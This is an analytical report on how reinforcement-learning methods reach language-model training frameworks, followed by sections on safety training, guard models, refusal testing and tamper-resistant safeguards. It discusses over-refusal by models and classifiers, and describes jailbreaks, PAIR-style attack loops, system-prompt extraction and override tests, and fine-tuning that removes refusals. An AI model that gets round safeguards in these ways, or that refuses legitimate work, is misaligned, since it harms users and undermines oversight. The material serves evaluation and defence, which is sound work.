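Pan started with 139,135 computer science preprints from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept the 6,939 whose titles or abstracts mention both language models and reinforcement learning. A paper counted as a general method if its main contribution was a new or modified part of reinforcement learning, presented as useful for language models in general rather than for a single task or field. There were 1,598 of these. A manual review of 200 papers matched the labels for 188.

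Pan then tracked the code of seven frameworks: verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo-RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL. All seven specialise in reinforcement learning for language models, offer several algorithms and have at least 2,000 GitHub stars. Pan counted a method as included even if it appeared only as an example or an experimental option on the main branch.

Of the 1,598 general methods, 37 (2.3 percent) reached at least one framework, and seven are now in three or more. The choice of frameworks makes little difference, since adding the four other frameworks that met the same criteria would raise the rate to 2.4 percent.

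Pan also lists 13 techniques that are in three or more frameworks. The figure of seven is lower because it counts papers, and DAPO, a single paper, supplies four techniques. The 13 also include CISPO and masked importance sampling, which come from model reports and so fall outside Pan's definition of a general method, and TIS, which came from a blog post.

| Method | Frameworks | Days from publication to first framework | Failure it addresses |
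| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clip-higher | 7 | 1 | Entropy collapse |
| GSPO | 7 | 3 | Mixture-of-experts instability, extreme ratios |
| Dynamic sampling | 6 | 17 | Groups with no signal |
| Dr. GRPO | 6 | −4 | Length bias |
| CISPO | 6 | 135 at most | Entropy collapse |
| TIS | 6 | Not given | Mismatch between generation and training |
| Masked importance sampling | 6 | 17 | Mismatch between generation and training |
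| REINFORCE++ | 5 | −55 | Cost of a value model, noisy updates |
| Token-level loss aggregation | 5 | 17 | Length bias |
| Overlong filtering and penalty | 5 | 17 | Noise from cut-off answers |
| Rollout routing replay | 5 | 31 | Mixture-of-experts instability, mismatch |
| SAPO | 3 | 8 | Extreme ratios |
| GDPO | 3 | 7 | Loss of distinctions between several rewards |

Older papers had more time to be included, so Pan also compared how many papers from each quarterly cohort were included within 180 days. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the cohorts grew from 72 papers to 386, but the number included within 180 days stayed between five and seven, so the share fell from 6.9 to 1.3 percent. Maintainers had not slowed down, since frameworks added code for three general methods in the first quarter of 2025, ten in the fourth quarter and nine in the first quarter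 of 2026. A new paper's chances fell because the number of papers grew much faster than the number of methods added. The counts can't show whether the additional papers were weaker or whether maintainers never saw them.

When training frameworks add a method, they usually do so soon after it is published. Among the 49 recent methods with an exact date, the median time from publication to a first framework was 30 days, and five frameworks added GSPO within a week. This median excludes methods that no framework added, so it is a poor forecast for a new paper. Speed also varies widely between frameworks, from a median of 25 days for verl to 170 for AReaL.

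Small differences in dating can change these lags. Pan gives no lag for TIS because the catalogue dates the blog post only to August 2025. The post is dated August 5, and Pan records the first implementation on August 6, so the lag was one day. Dr. GRPO's lag is negative because the code reached a framework on March 22, before the preprint server posted the paper on March 26. The paper itself is dated March 21, one day before the code.

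Inventors wrote little of the code that brought the 13 methods into training frameworks. Frameworks added the methods 70 times in all. Named people who were not authors on the method's paper wrote the code in 40 of these cases, and the paper's authors wrote it in six. Most of the other 24 cases involve usernames that Pan could not match to a person.

### Methods that no framework included

Pan searched 26,960 public issues, discussions and pull requests (proposed code changes) for the other 1,561 general methods. For 1,500 of them, nobody had linked the paper or quoted its title. A search by method name found mentions of 13 of these, leaving about 95 percent of the 1,561 with no mention. Maintainers may have known about more methods from private chat groups, which leave no public trace.

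Maintainers declined 12 of the 40 methods (30 percent) that people proposed in the threads Pan coded, or redirected them elsewhere, such as to a separate repository. Those 12 are less than 1 percent of all 1,561 methods, but that figure understates how often maintainers turn methods away, because most of the 1,561 were never proposed in those threads. Ten of the 12 were proposed to TRL, whose maintainers often cited low demand or the burden of maintaining another option, and the other two to slime.

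Of 28 pull requests for methods that had not been added to a framework, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days. In 13 of those 17, nobody who had previously merged code into the framework had replied. Reviewers raised concerns in 60 of the 88 pull requests that did add methods, mostly about design or missing tests, and the proposers revised their code in 49. Similar shares of the two groups included training results, with 26 of the 88 successful pull requests and nine of the 28 others doing so.

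Once a method was in, it usually stayed. Maintainers later removed only four of 114 additions.

Users give maintainers little indication of which methods would help them. Of 7,075 issues and discussions opened since January 2025, Pan found 48 that report a training failure. Twelve of these mention the mismatch that TIS corrects, and 23 describe a collapse without giving a cause. No thread that Pan read mentions sparse reward, where the model succeeds too rarely to learn much, although 218 of the general methods address it. People may describe problems differently in issues than in abstracts, so this doesn't prove that sparse reward is rare.

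### Repeating the measurement

Someone who wants to update Pan's count or apply it to another kind of method can follow these steps:

1. Choose the frameworks by a written rule, and record the exact version of each one's code.
2. Find where each framework lists its algorithms and settings, and read those places at every change to the main branch. Match each option to a method. Clip-higher, for example, is `clip_ratio_high` in verl and `epsilon_high` in TRL.
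3. Search the full code history for the papers' identifiers. This turned up nine implemented methods that Pan had missed by reading the options.
4. Build the list of papers from complete metadata, because keyword searches miss some names. DAPO's abstract spells out its name in bold initials, which the search software can't read as a word.
5. Label the papers under fixed rules, and relabel a sample.
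6. Compare papers over equal periods. Treat a date as an upper bound if the code arrived in a bulk release.
7. Search the public threads by identifier, title and method name, and keep a quotation for every judgement.

Pan has published the data, the code and a tracker that checks the frameworks every week. Pan's snapshots date from mid-October 2026, except for OpenRLHF, whose main branch had not changed since September 17.

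The result is a count of available options, which can overstate or understate use. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model whose developers added 28 extensions to NeMo-RL, including several variants of the loss. They left all the variants off by default, so a count of the options in their code would include methods they may never have run. Conversely, TRL made token-level loss aggregation the default in August 2025, so anyone who has kept its default settings since then has used the method, whether or not they mention it. It therefore helps to record whether each method is a default, an option or an example, as Pan does.

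### What developers of large models report

For a second, more direct measure of use, Pan read the reports on 13 open-weight models or model families with at least 100 billion parameters and recorded which of the 13 methods each developer said it had used.

| Report | Date | Stated as used | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | None | |
| Llama-Nemotron | May 2025 | None | |
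| MiniMax-M1 | Jun 2025 | Dynamic sampling, token-level loss, overlong penalty | Source of CISPO; dropped clip-higher |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | None | |
| gpt-oss | Aug 2025 | None | |
| GLM-4.5 | Aug 2025 | Dynamic sampling, token-level loss | |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | Sep 2025 | Clip-higher, Dr. GRPO, token-level loss | Variants of dynamic sampling and overlong handling |
| Ring-1T | Oct 2025 | None | Source of masked importance sampling; compared it with TIS |
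| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | None | Variant of rollout routing replay |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | Jan 2026 | GSPO | |
| MiniMax-M2 | May 2026 | CISPO | |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Jun 2026 | Masked importance sampling | |
| Ling and Ring 2.6 | Jun 2026 | None | Variant of masked importance sampling |

Developers report using eight of the 13 methods, but the evidence for each is thin, with only 11 statements in the whole table. Token-level loss appears in three reports, dynamic sampling in two, and the other six methods in one each. Only MiniMax, which invented CISPO, reports using it, while outside developers report using the other seven.

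Usage rates are very uncertain because most of the reports don't mention most of the methods. One developer reports using clip-higher, one dropped it, and 11 don't mention it. R1, one of those 11, came out before clip-higher, so only the other ten could have used it. The share of the 13 developers that used it could therefore be anywhere from 8 to 85 percent.

The methods also had unequal chances to appear. SAPO came out in late November 2025, so at most five of the reports could have included it, and the developers had probably already finished some of the training those reports describe. Its absence is therefore little evidence of low use. REINFORCE++ came out in the first week of January 2025, so nearly all the developers had time to use it, and since none reports using it, the evidence of low use is somewhat stronger.

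The reports on M1 and Ring-1T support Pan's codes but show how much judgement they involve. MiniMax cites the Dr. GRPO and DAPO papers as sources for M1's token-level loss, but its formula still divides by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO removes. Leaving Dr. GRPO out of M1's row was sensible, though it would qualify under a literal reading of Pan's rule, which accepts a citation as a statement of use. Inclusion AI compared TIS with masking on a much smaller model than Ring-1T, so the result doesn't show how TIS would have performed on Ring-1T.

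Developers of large models mostly state the methods that six or seven frameworks offer. That might suggest that frameworks bring academic methods to large developers, but influence could also have run the other way:

- CISPO began in a large model. MiniMax used it for M1, and the frameworks added it afterwards.
- The Qwen team had already applied GSPO to its newest Qwen3 models when it published the method, and the first framework added it three days later.
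- Inclusion AI published masked importance sampling in October 2025, and a framework had it 17 days later. NVIDIA then stated it for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it trained with its own framework, NeMo-RL. NVIDIA's engineers could have learned of it from the report, from the framework or from their own experiments. Pan also notes that several groups proposed the idea at nearly the same time.

Pan read the latest version of each report, and developers can revise a report after release, so the order can't be determined even from the dates. Interviews or the developers' internal code histories could show it.

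### Where the 13 methods came from

Pan doesn't list affiliations for each method, but the original papers give most of them. Entries marked "to confirm" are based on author lists or how people usually credit the method.

| Source | Methods | Affiliations | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO | Clip-higher, dynamic sampling, token-level loss, overlong handling | ByteDance, Tsinghua, University of Hong Kong | Mixed |
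| Dr. GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Sea AI Lab, National University of Singapore, Singapore Management University | Mixed |
| TIS blog post | TIS | UC San Diego, Microsoft Research | Mixed |
| GSPO | GSPO | Alibaba | Company |
| MiniMax-M1 | CISPO | MiniMax | Company |
| Ring-1T | Masked importance sampling | Inclusion AI | Company |
| SAPO | SAPO | Alibaba | Company, to confirm |
| GDPO | GDPO | NVIDIA, perhaps with others | Company or mixed, to confirm |
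| Rollout routing replay | Rollout routing replay | Xiaomi and Peking University | Mixed, to confirm |
| REINFORCE++ | REINFORCE++ | Several developers of OpenRLHF | To confirm |

None of the nine methods with known affiliations came from a university alone. Six had both university and company authors, and three had only company authors. Affiliations are unknown for the other four, but SAPO and GDPO probably had company authors too. Nine of SAPO's ten listed authors also wrote the GSPO paper, and GDPO shares most of its authors with an earlier NVIDIA method. That leaves at most two of the 13 methods, rollout routing replay and REINFORCE++, that could be purely academic.

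University researchers therefore contributed to at least six of the 13 methods, but four of those six come from DAPO. DAPO is also the source of four of the eight methods that large developers report. Five of those eight have mixed origins; excluding DAPO, one of four does. A claim that academic work shapes large models' reinforcement learning would depend heavily on how much of DAPO is the work of Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong rather than ByteDance.

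TIS has the best claim to being led equally by academia and industry, because its two lead authors contributed equally. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, 2025) lists Yao at UC San Diego, and *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training* lists Liu at Microsoft Research. Six frameworks offer the method, but none of the 13 reports states that a developer trained a large model with it.

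### Why no safety method appears

None of the 13 methods targets a safety failure, such as helping with a harmful request or deceiving a user. They keep training runs stable, make them more efficient or stop answers from growing too long. This is weak evidence about safety research, which Pan did not set out to study and would mostly have missed. Pan looked mainly for changes to the algorithm, while safety work often changes the data or the rewards. A paper on training refusals with a new safety reward would count as an application of reinforcement learning, which Pan excludes from general methods. The count also excludes DPO-style training, SFT and ordinary reward modelling.

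The algorithms still matter for safety because developers also use them to train safe behaviour. Inclusion AI trained Ring-1T with masked importance sampling in a reasoning stage of reinforcement learning, then with ordinary GRPO in an RLHF stage whose aims included safety. A count of new methods would leave out GRPO, the algorithm Inclusion AI used for the safety training.

The change most relevant to safety may be the removal of the KL penalty, which is a setting in every framework and is off by default in TRL. Pan found that four of the 13 reports describe removing it. Liu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when a program checks the answers, because the penalty's main purpose is to keep the model's outputs within the range that a learned reward model scores accurately. That argument doesn't cover training on human preferences, yet Inclusion AI also set the penalty to zero in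 Ring-1T's RLHF stage. The published results don't show whether this did harm, because the benchmarks that *Every Step Evolves* groups under "alignment" measure chat preference, creative writing and instruction following, and none of them tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

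## Safety training, written policies and guard models

Safety training usually changes the examples or the rewards, not the algorithm, so a coder has to look for it in the safety sections of reports and model cards. Most of the methods named there come from companies. University research appears more often in the attacks, datasets and tests that developers use alongside those methods.

### How the training methods work

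A good model declines to help a user who asks how to open the lock on a neighbour's door while the neighbour is away, but helps a user who has lost the key to their own shed and asks how to get the padlock off.

The simplest method of safety training is to include refusals in the SFT data. If the data refuses every question about locks, the model may learn to refuse all of them, so developers add harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and give them helpful answers. Ai2 trained Tülu 3 on about 111,000 examples from three safety datasets, roughly 12 percent of its SFT data. One of the three, WildJailbreak, includes harmless prompts written to resemble attacks.

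For Llama 2 (July 2023), Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and combined them with a rule:

- If the prompt carries a safety tag, or the answer's safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

Suppose only the question about the neighbour's door carries a safety tag.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
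| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour's door, gives instructions | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Neighbour's door, declines | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Own shed, gives instructions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Own shed, declines | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Training then moves the model toward the right response to both requests. But if someone wrongly tags the shed question, its rewards become 0.60 for helping and 0.99 for declining, and the model learns to refuse. A safety reward model can therefore cause over-refusal even when its scores are sensible.

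Peking University's Safe RLHF is the closest academic counterpart. It also trains separate models for helpfulness and harm, but it maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. It raises the penalty for harm whenever average harm exceeds the limit.

Anthropic's constitutional AI (December 2022) replaces people's judgements of harm with those of a model guided by a written list of principles. The model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer against one principle and rewrites it, and developers fine-tune the model on the rewrites. A model then compares pairs of answers under the same principles, and developers use its choices to train a preference model for reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's experiments, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

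Rule-based rewards, which OpenAI published in 2024, break a policy into short statements that are true or false of an answer. A grader model estimates the probability of each, and the training reward becomes

helpfulness reward + Σ (weight × probability that the statement is true)

Suppose "declines the request" has a weight of 2 and "lectures the user" has a weight of −1. If the grader gives these statements probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for one refusal, that refusal receives a rule score of 1.85. A refusal with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 receives 1.00. Training therefore favours the refusal without the lecture. A developer who changes the policy can edit the statements without collecting new human comparisons.

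More recent developers use written rubrics in a similar way, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2-Flash. DeepSeek no longer uses reward models that return only a score. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, for V4's hard-to-check tasks, the company wrote rubrics and had the model being trained judge the answers, and that it also used reinforcement learning to improve the judging.

Deliberative alignment, another OpenAI method, teaches a model to reason about a policy it can no longer see:

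1. A reasoning model receives a prompt along with the relevant policy. It writes reasoning that refers to the policy, then an answer.
2. A judge model that has the policy scores the results, and developers keep the good ones.
3. Developers run SFT on the prompt, reasoning and answer, but remove the policy from the prompt, so the model has to learn its content.
4. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the policy without seeing the reasoning.

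Meta had already done something similar to removing the policy when it trained Llama 2. It generated answers with a short instruction to be safe, then trained the model to give those answers without the instruction.

OpenAI hides a model's reasoning from the judge during training so that the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company put no direct training pressure on either model's reasoning. It warns that the reasoning can therefore contain text that breaks OpenAI's policies, and that developers shouldn't show it to users without filtering.

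The instruction hierarchy deals with conflicts between instructions. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on examples of conflicting messages to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. If a shop's system message says never to reveal a discount code, the model should keep the code private even when a customer claims to be the manager.

### Guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. Meta's Llama Guard (December 2023) takes a conversation and a list of harm categories, then labels the conversation safe or unsafe and names the category. Google's ShieldGemma gives a probability that the text breaks a policy, so an operator can choose how strict to be. IBM's Granite Guardian also detects jailbreak attempts and answers that the source documents don't support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b applies whatever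 written policy the operator supplies. OpenAI recommends it for classifying content and suggests the ordinary gpt-oss models for chat.

A strict guard model can block more harmless messages than harmful ones, because harmful messages are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a guard model catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. It blocks 90 harmful messages and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 4 percent of what it blocks is harmful.

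A coder should give each guard model its own row, because someone who downloads Llama 4 without Llama Guard doesn't get the guard model's protection. A classifier can still affect a chat model's weights indirectly. For example, NVIDIA used one to filter Nemotron 3 Super's safety examples.

### What recent releases state

As in the earlier table of preference methods, "to confirm" marks entries based on how people commonly describe a release. The entry on GLM-5.2's results comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai is the current name of Zhipu.

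| Release | Safety training | Data | Origin of method | Safety results | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss | Deliberative alignment and instruction hierarchy | OpenAI's own | In-house | Yes, by category | Developer |
| Llama 4 | Safety fine-tuning | Vendor-written and synthetic | In-house | To confirm | To confirm |
| Gemma 3 | SFT and RLHF against Google's content policies | Not named | In-house | Summary only | To confirm |
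| Qwen3 | No separate safety stage; guard models followed | Not named | None stated | To confirm | To confirm |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Alignment tasks within mixed reinforcement learning | Not named | In-house | To confirm | To confirm |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No safety step named in the post-training pipeline | Not named | None stated | To confirm | Developer |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Safety teacher, with a model grading against rubrics | To confirm | In-house | None among 12 benchmarks | Developer |
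| Kimi K2 | Reinforcement learning on prompts from an attack loop | Seed prompts written by people | Resembles PAIR | Yes | To confirm |
| Kimi K3 | To confirm | To confirm | To confirm | To confirm | To confirm |
| GLM-5 | To confirm | To confirm | To confirm | None for GLM-5.2's safeguards | CAISI |
| Nemotron 3 Super | SFT based on deliberative alignment; jailbreaks found with PAIR | Includes the 45,000 examples kept for Ultra | OpenAI and university | To confirm | Developer |
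| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT based on deliberative alignment; teacher for hidden instructions | About 135,000 SFT examples | OpenAI; teacher disputed | None on jailbreaks or hidden instructions | Developer |
| Olmo 3 | Refusals and helpful look-alikes in SFT, then DPO | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot | Ai2 and university partners | Yes, after each stage | Developer; datasets to confirm |
| Apertus | Language model scores contested topics against a charter | Swiss AI Charter | Variant of Anthropic's method | To confirm | Developer |

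K3 stays blank because Moonshot's report on K2 isn't evidence of how it trained a later model.

Deliberative alignment is the only named training method in the table that a second company clearly says it used, though the two companies' versions differ in scope. NVIDIA's Nemotron examples follow the SFT part of OpenAI's method, while Super's reinforcement learning used jailbreaks found with PAIR. Apertus used AI feedback guided by a written document, but a strict coder could exclude it from constitutional AI because the model doesn't rewrite its own answers.

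PAIR, an attack from the University of Pennsylvania, is the clearest academic contribution in the table. Moonshot reportedly used a similar loop to produce training prompts for Kimi K2, with one model writing attacks, another answering and a third judging the result. Attacks may spread more easily than training methods because a developer can run one against its own model and add the successful prompts to an existing pipeline. To use Safe RLHF, a developer would have to train a harm model and change the training objective, and no row in the table records its use. This pattern is suggestive at best because many entries still need to be confirmed.

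The public safety datasets are reused mainly in Ai2's own models. WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot appear in both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and other developers get some of Ai2's safety data when they reuse a whole preference mix, as AMD did for Instella-MoE. HH-RLHF is older and better known, but the Rufus-Air developers used only its prompts. The largest developers mostly describe private data or don't name a dataset. Public safety tests are more widely used than public safety training data. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak test, and outside testers use it too.

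In July 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel pointed out in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta had not published an assessment of its newest open-weight models against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

### A stated method with a weaker effect

OpenAI's gpt-oss results show why the table needs both columns. The figures are the percentage of tests each model passed, with OpenAI's closed o4-mini for comparison.

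| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 97.9 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Resisting a user's attempt to override the system message | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
| Withholding a phrase that the developer message forbids | 90.9 | 66.1 | 91.2 |

The open models match o4-mini on known jailbreaks, but both are clearly worse at keeping the system prompt secret and resisting overrides. OpenAI says it doesn't know why, but concludes that a developer who relies on the system message to block a jailbreak may get less protection from gpt-oss than OpenAI gets from o4-mini. Both open models should be coded "stated" for the instruction hierarchy, but the smaller one fails about a third of the tests in the last two rows, which a single entry for the release would hide.

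These are also OpenAI's own tests. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that many leading models perform differently under independent testing than in their developers' reports.

### Checking a stated method against behaviour

A tester can check a safety claim on the downloaded weights as follows:

1. Turn the stated method into a prediction. The instruction hierarchy predicts that the model will obey the system message when a user contradicts it. Refusal training predicts refusals, and the developer's examples may indicate of what.
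2. Record the exact version of the weights, the numerical precision, the system prompt and whether the model reasons before answering. Then reproduce a capability score that the developer published. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks to rule out a faulty setup.
3. Pair each harmful request with a legitimate one that looks similar.
4. Test direct questions, jailbreaks and multi-step tasks with tools, and report them separately.
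5. Grade how much useful detail an answer contains as well as whether the model complied, and grade any visible reasoning apart from the final answer.
6. Where the developer released checkpoints, as Ai2 did, run the same tests before and after the safety stage. Without them, the tests show behaviour but can't tie it to a method.

Pairing harmful requests with legitimate ones prevents a model that refuses everything from looking safe. A simple summary is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on legitimate ones. A model that refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 40 percent of legitimate ones scores 55, while one that refuses 85 and 5 percent scores 80. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public test suite that pairs requests for attack code with legitimate security questions.

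The number of tries also affects the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7 percent of the time, and the same safeguard would score 93 percent on a test with one try per request.

### GLM-5.2 under two evaluations

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 on offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

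It would be easy to conclude that Z.ai did no safety training. CAISI's results make that unlikely.

| CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most, even with a public jailbreak |
| 10 tasks that involve building a working exploit with tools | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |
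| Public attacks that hide instructions in emails, calendars or documents | No successful attack |

The model refuses when a user states a malicious purpose but carries out technically similar work when the request looks like an ordinary engineering task, so it seems to react to openly malicious wording. SaferAI's result probably reflects the kind of task it set, and "refused none" shouldn't be quoted as the model's general refusal rate. The finding is still serious, because a capable attacker doesn't need to state a purpose.

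CAISI found no refusals in its exploit test, but the test had only 10 tasks, so the true refusal rate for such tasks could be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. SaferAI's similar result makes a high rate less likely.

Both comparisons with closed models are harder to interpret. In its safeguard comparisons, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the closed models with their makers' classifiers switched on. The difference in results therefore reflects both training and outside filters, so it doesn't measure how much better the closed models' training is.

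It is also unclear from the refusals how GLM-5.2 learned to refuse. It could have learned from SFT examples, a reward model, rubrics or another model's outputs. Z.ai reported no safeguard results, so the refusals are evidence of some safety training but don't justify coding GLM-5.2 for any particular method.

### Scale's before-and-after tests of Nemotron

A before-and-after test on one model gives better evidence about a method. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (December 1, 2026) describes several such tests. Scale, which sells training data and services, trained NVIDIA's released models further and tested each on harmful requests and their legitimate counterparts.

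For weapons, attacks and similar dangers, Scale used its own FORTRESS benchmark, which has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes. Scale trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with SFT on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts. To improve the answers the model gives after reasoning, Scale added examples generated by open-weight models, then ran DPO.

| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on FORTRESS (lower is better) | Before | After |
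| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk score, with reasoning | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Risk score, without reasoning | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Over-refusal score, with reasoning | 8.0 | 12.5 |

SFT alone lowered the risk score with reasoning to 20.8 and added no refusals of harmless requests. The later stages lowered the risk score by another 5.5 points and raised over-refusal by 4.5. Scale could have stopped after SFT, and a customer whose users mostly ask legitimate questions might prefer that version.

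Reasoning lowered the risk score more than the extra training did. The trained model without reasoning still has a higher risk score than the untrained model with reasoning. Anyone comparing two models' safety needs to know whether the testers had reasoning on.

In another experiment, Scale wrote 260 requests to profile people, such as flagging which job candidates are probably foreign-born, and paired each with a lawful request for the same task without the profiling. Scale trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt with GSPO, using NVIDIA's NeMo-RL framework. Training raised the share of profiling requests the model declined from 8 percent to 59 percent, and it completed 99.8 percent of the lawful requests both before and after. In two areas absent from the training data, tenant screening and enforcement, it declined 54 percent of the profiling requests. This is good evidence that it learned something broader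 than the training examples, although it still complied with about four in ten profiling requests overall.

The profiling run took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186 in computing, not counting the staff time needed to write and check the requests. This suggests that computing costs alone don't explain why a developer would release a model with a gap like this one.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in these results, which it uses in *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) to advertise its post-training service. Scale also wrote both the FORTRESS benchmark and the safety data, so the model may have improved partly because its training prompts resembled the test. To its credit, Scale published the rise in over-refusal and the remaining failures. An independent test on prompts from another source would be stronger evidence than further results from Scale. The work also doesn't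 count as uptake by NVIDIA, since Scale did the training after NVIDIA had released the models.

### Why a thin safety section can mislead

Developers who run a hosted service can block a request before it reaches the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all depend on controlling access, so a developer can't apply them everywhere once the weights are public. Refusal training is among the measures that remain. A developer may have done much of its safety work on the hosted service, and the download doesn't include that work.

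In Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Moonshot's service blocked a few prompts before they reached Kimi, and the testers rightly left those out of the model's score. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study, which also promotes adding a guardrail layer. On standard refusal tests, Kimi and Nemotron came close to Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek V4 did worse but still refused most of the harmful requests, although its post-training pipeline has no named safety step. The rubrics DeepSeek wrote for hard-to-check tasks may have covered refusals, or the behaviour may have come from earlier data.

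The rubric explanation is plausible because DeepSeek's revised report on R1, an earlier model, describes a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. A reader who coded only V4's pipeline would miss this earlier work, but the R1 report doesn't show what DeepSeek did for V4.

Chinese developers may also have done safety work on harms that Western testers don't measure. According to The Next Web's summary, Graham Webster of Stanford told TechCrunch that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. A model trained extensively on what those rules cover could still help build an exploit.

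Developers have another reason to limit refusals, which is that security staff need help with the same vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. A model that refuses them loses legitimate users without stopping an attacker who can switch to another open model. Developers can also take safety measures that a training report won't record. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company worked with vetted security partners during that time. The delay shows that Z.ai took the risk seriously, but only tests of the released weights can show whether the work made the model safer.

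## Filtered training data, unlearning and resistance to tampering

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, which can undo the refusals its developer put in. Researchers call this tampering. It is sometimes deliberate and sometimes accidental, as when a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents and the model then refuses less. Anyone running the weights can also leave out a guard model. Several research groups have therefore tried to build safeguards into the weights that are hard to train away. Much of this work comes from universities and nonprofits, so its uptake is a fair test of whether academic safety research reaches released models.

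### How the methods work

Pretraining data filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject from the data used to train the base model. Later training cannot restore knowledge the model never had, so a tamperer would have to find good material and teach the subject from the beginning. Only a developer that trains its own base model can use this method.

The other methods start from a finished model. Unlearning tries to take a subject out again. Its best-known version is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which researchers led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in 2024. RMU works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. It trains the model to minimise

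‖h(harmful) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(harmless) − h₀(harmless)‖²

- h is the activation at a chosen layer in the model being trained, and h₀ is the same activation in the original model.
- u is a random direction, fixed at the start, and c sets how far along it the target lies.
- α sets the weight of the second term, which keeps activations for harmless text where they were.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and a passage on a dangerous subject produced (3, 4). If the random target is (6, −8), the first term starts at 3² + 12² = 153 and falls as training moves the activation towards the target. Later layers then receive a signal unrelated to the passage, so the model's answer should be wrong or garbled.

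Circuit breakers also scramble activations for harmful text, but without a fixed target. Training only pushes the new activation to a right angle with the old one. In the example, the old activation is (3, 4), so the new one could be (4, −3), because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0.

Tamper-resistant training simulates tampering while the model is being trained. TAR, the best-known example, repeatedly trains a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how much the copy has learned, and adjusts the original so that the same training would teach it less. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's activations to bring out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

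RMU, circuit breakers and TAR share a weakness in principle. They train a model that has already learned the subject, and this training may leave the knowledge in place and only stop the model from using it.

### Filtering tested from scratch

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering at a larger scale than earlier public studies, which had stayed below 2 billion parameters. Researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied the filter. They wanted to keep out biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a safer stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions on related but largely harmless biology.

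The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from specialist papers. Documents with fewer than two of these words go straight into the training data. About 92 percent of pretraining documents passed this way.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team kept those below a threshold.

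The first stage is a simple text search, so the slower classifier only had to process about a twelfth of the documents. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more blocklist words.

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either biology test.

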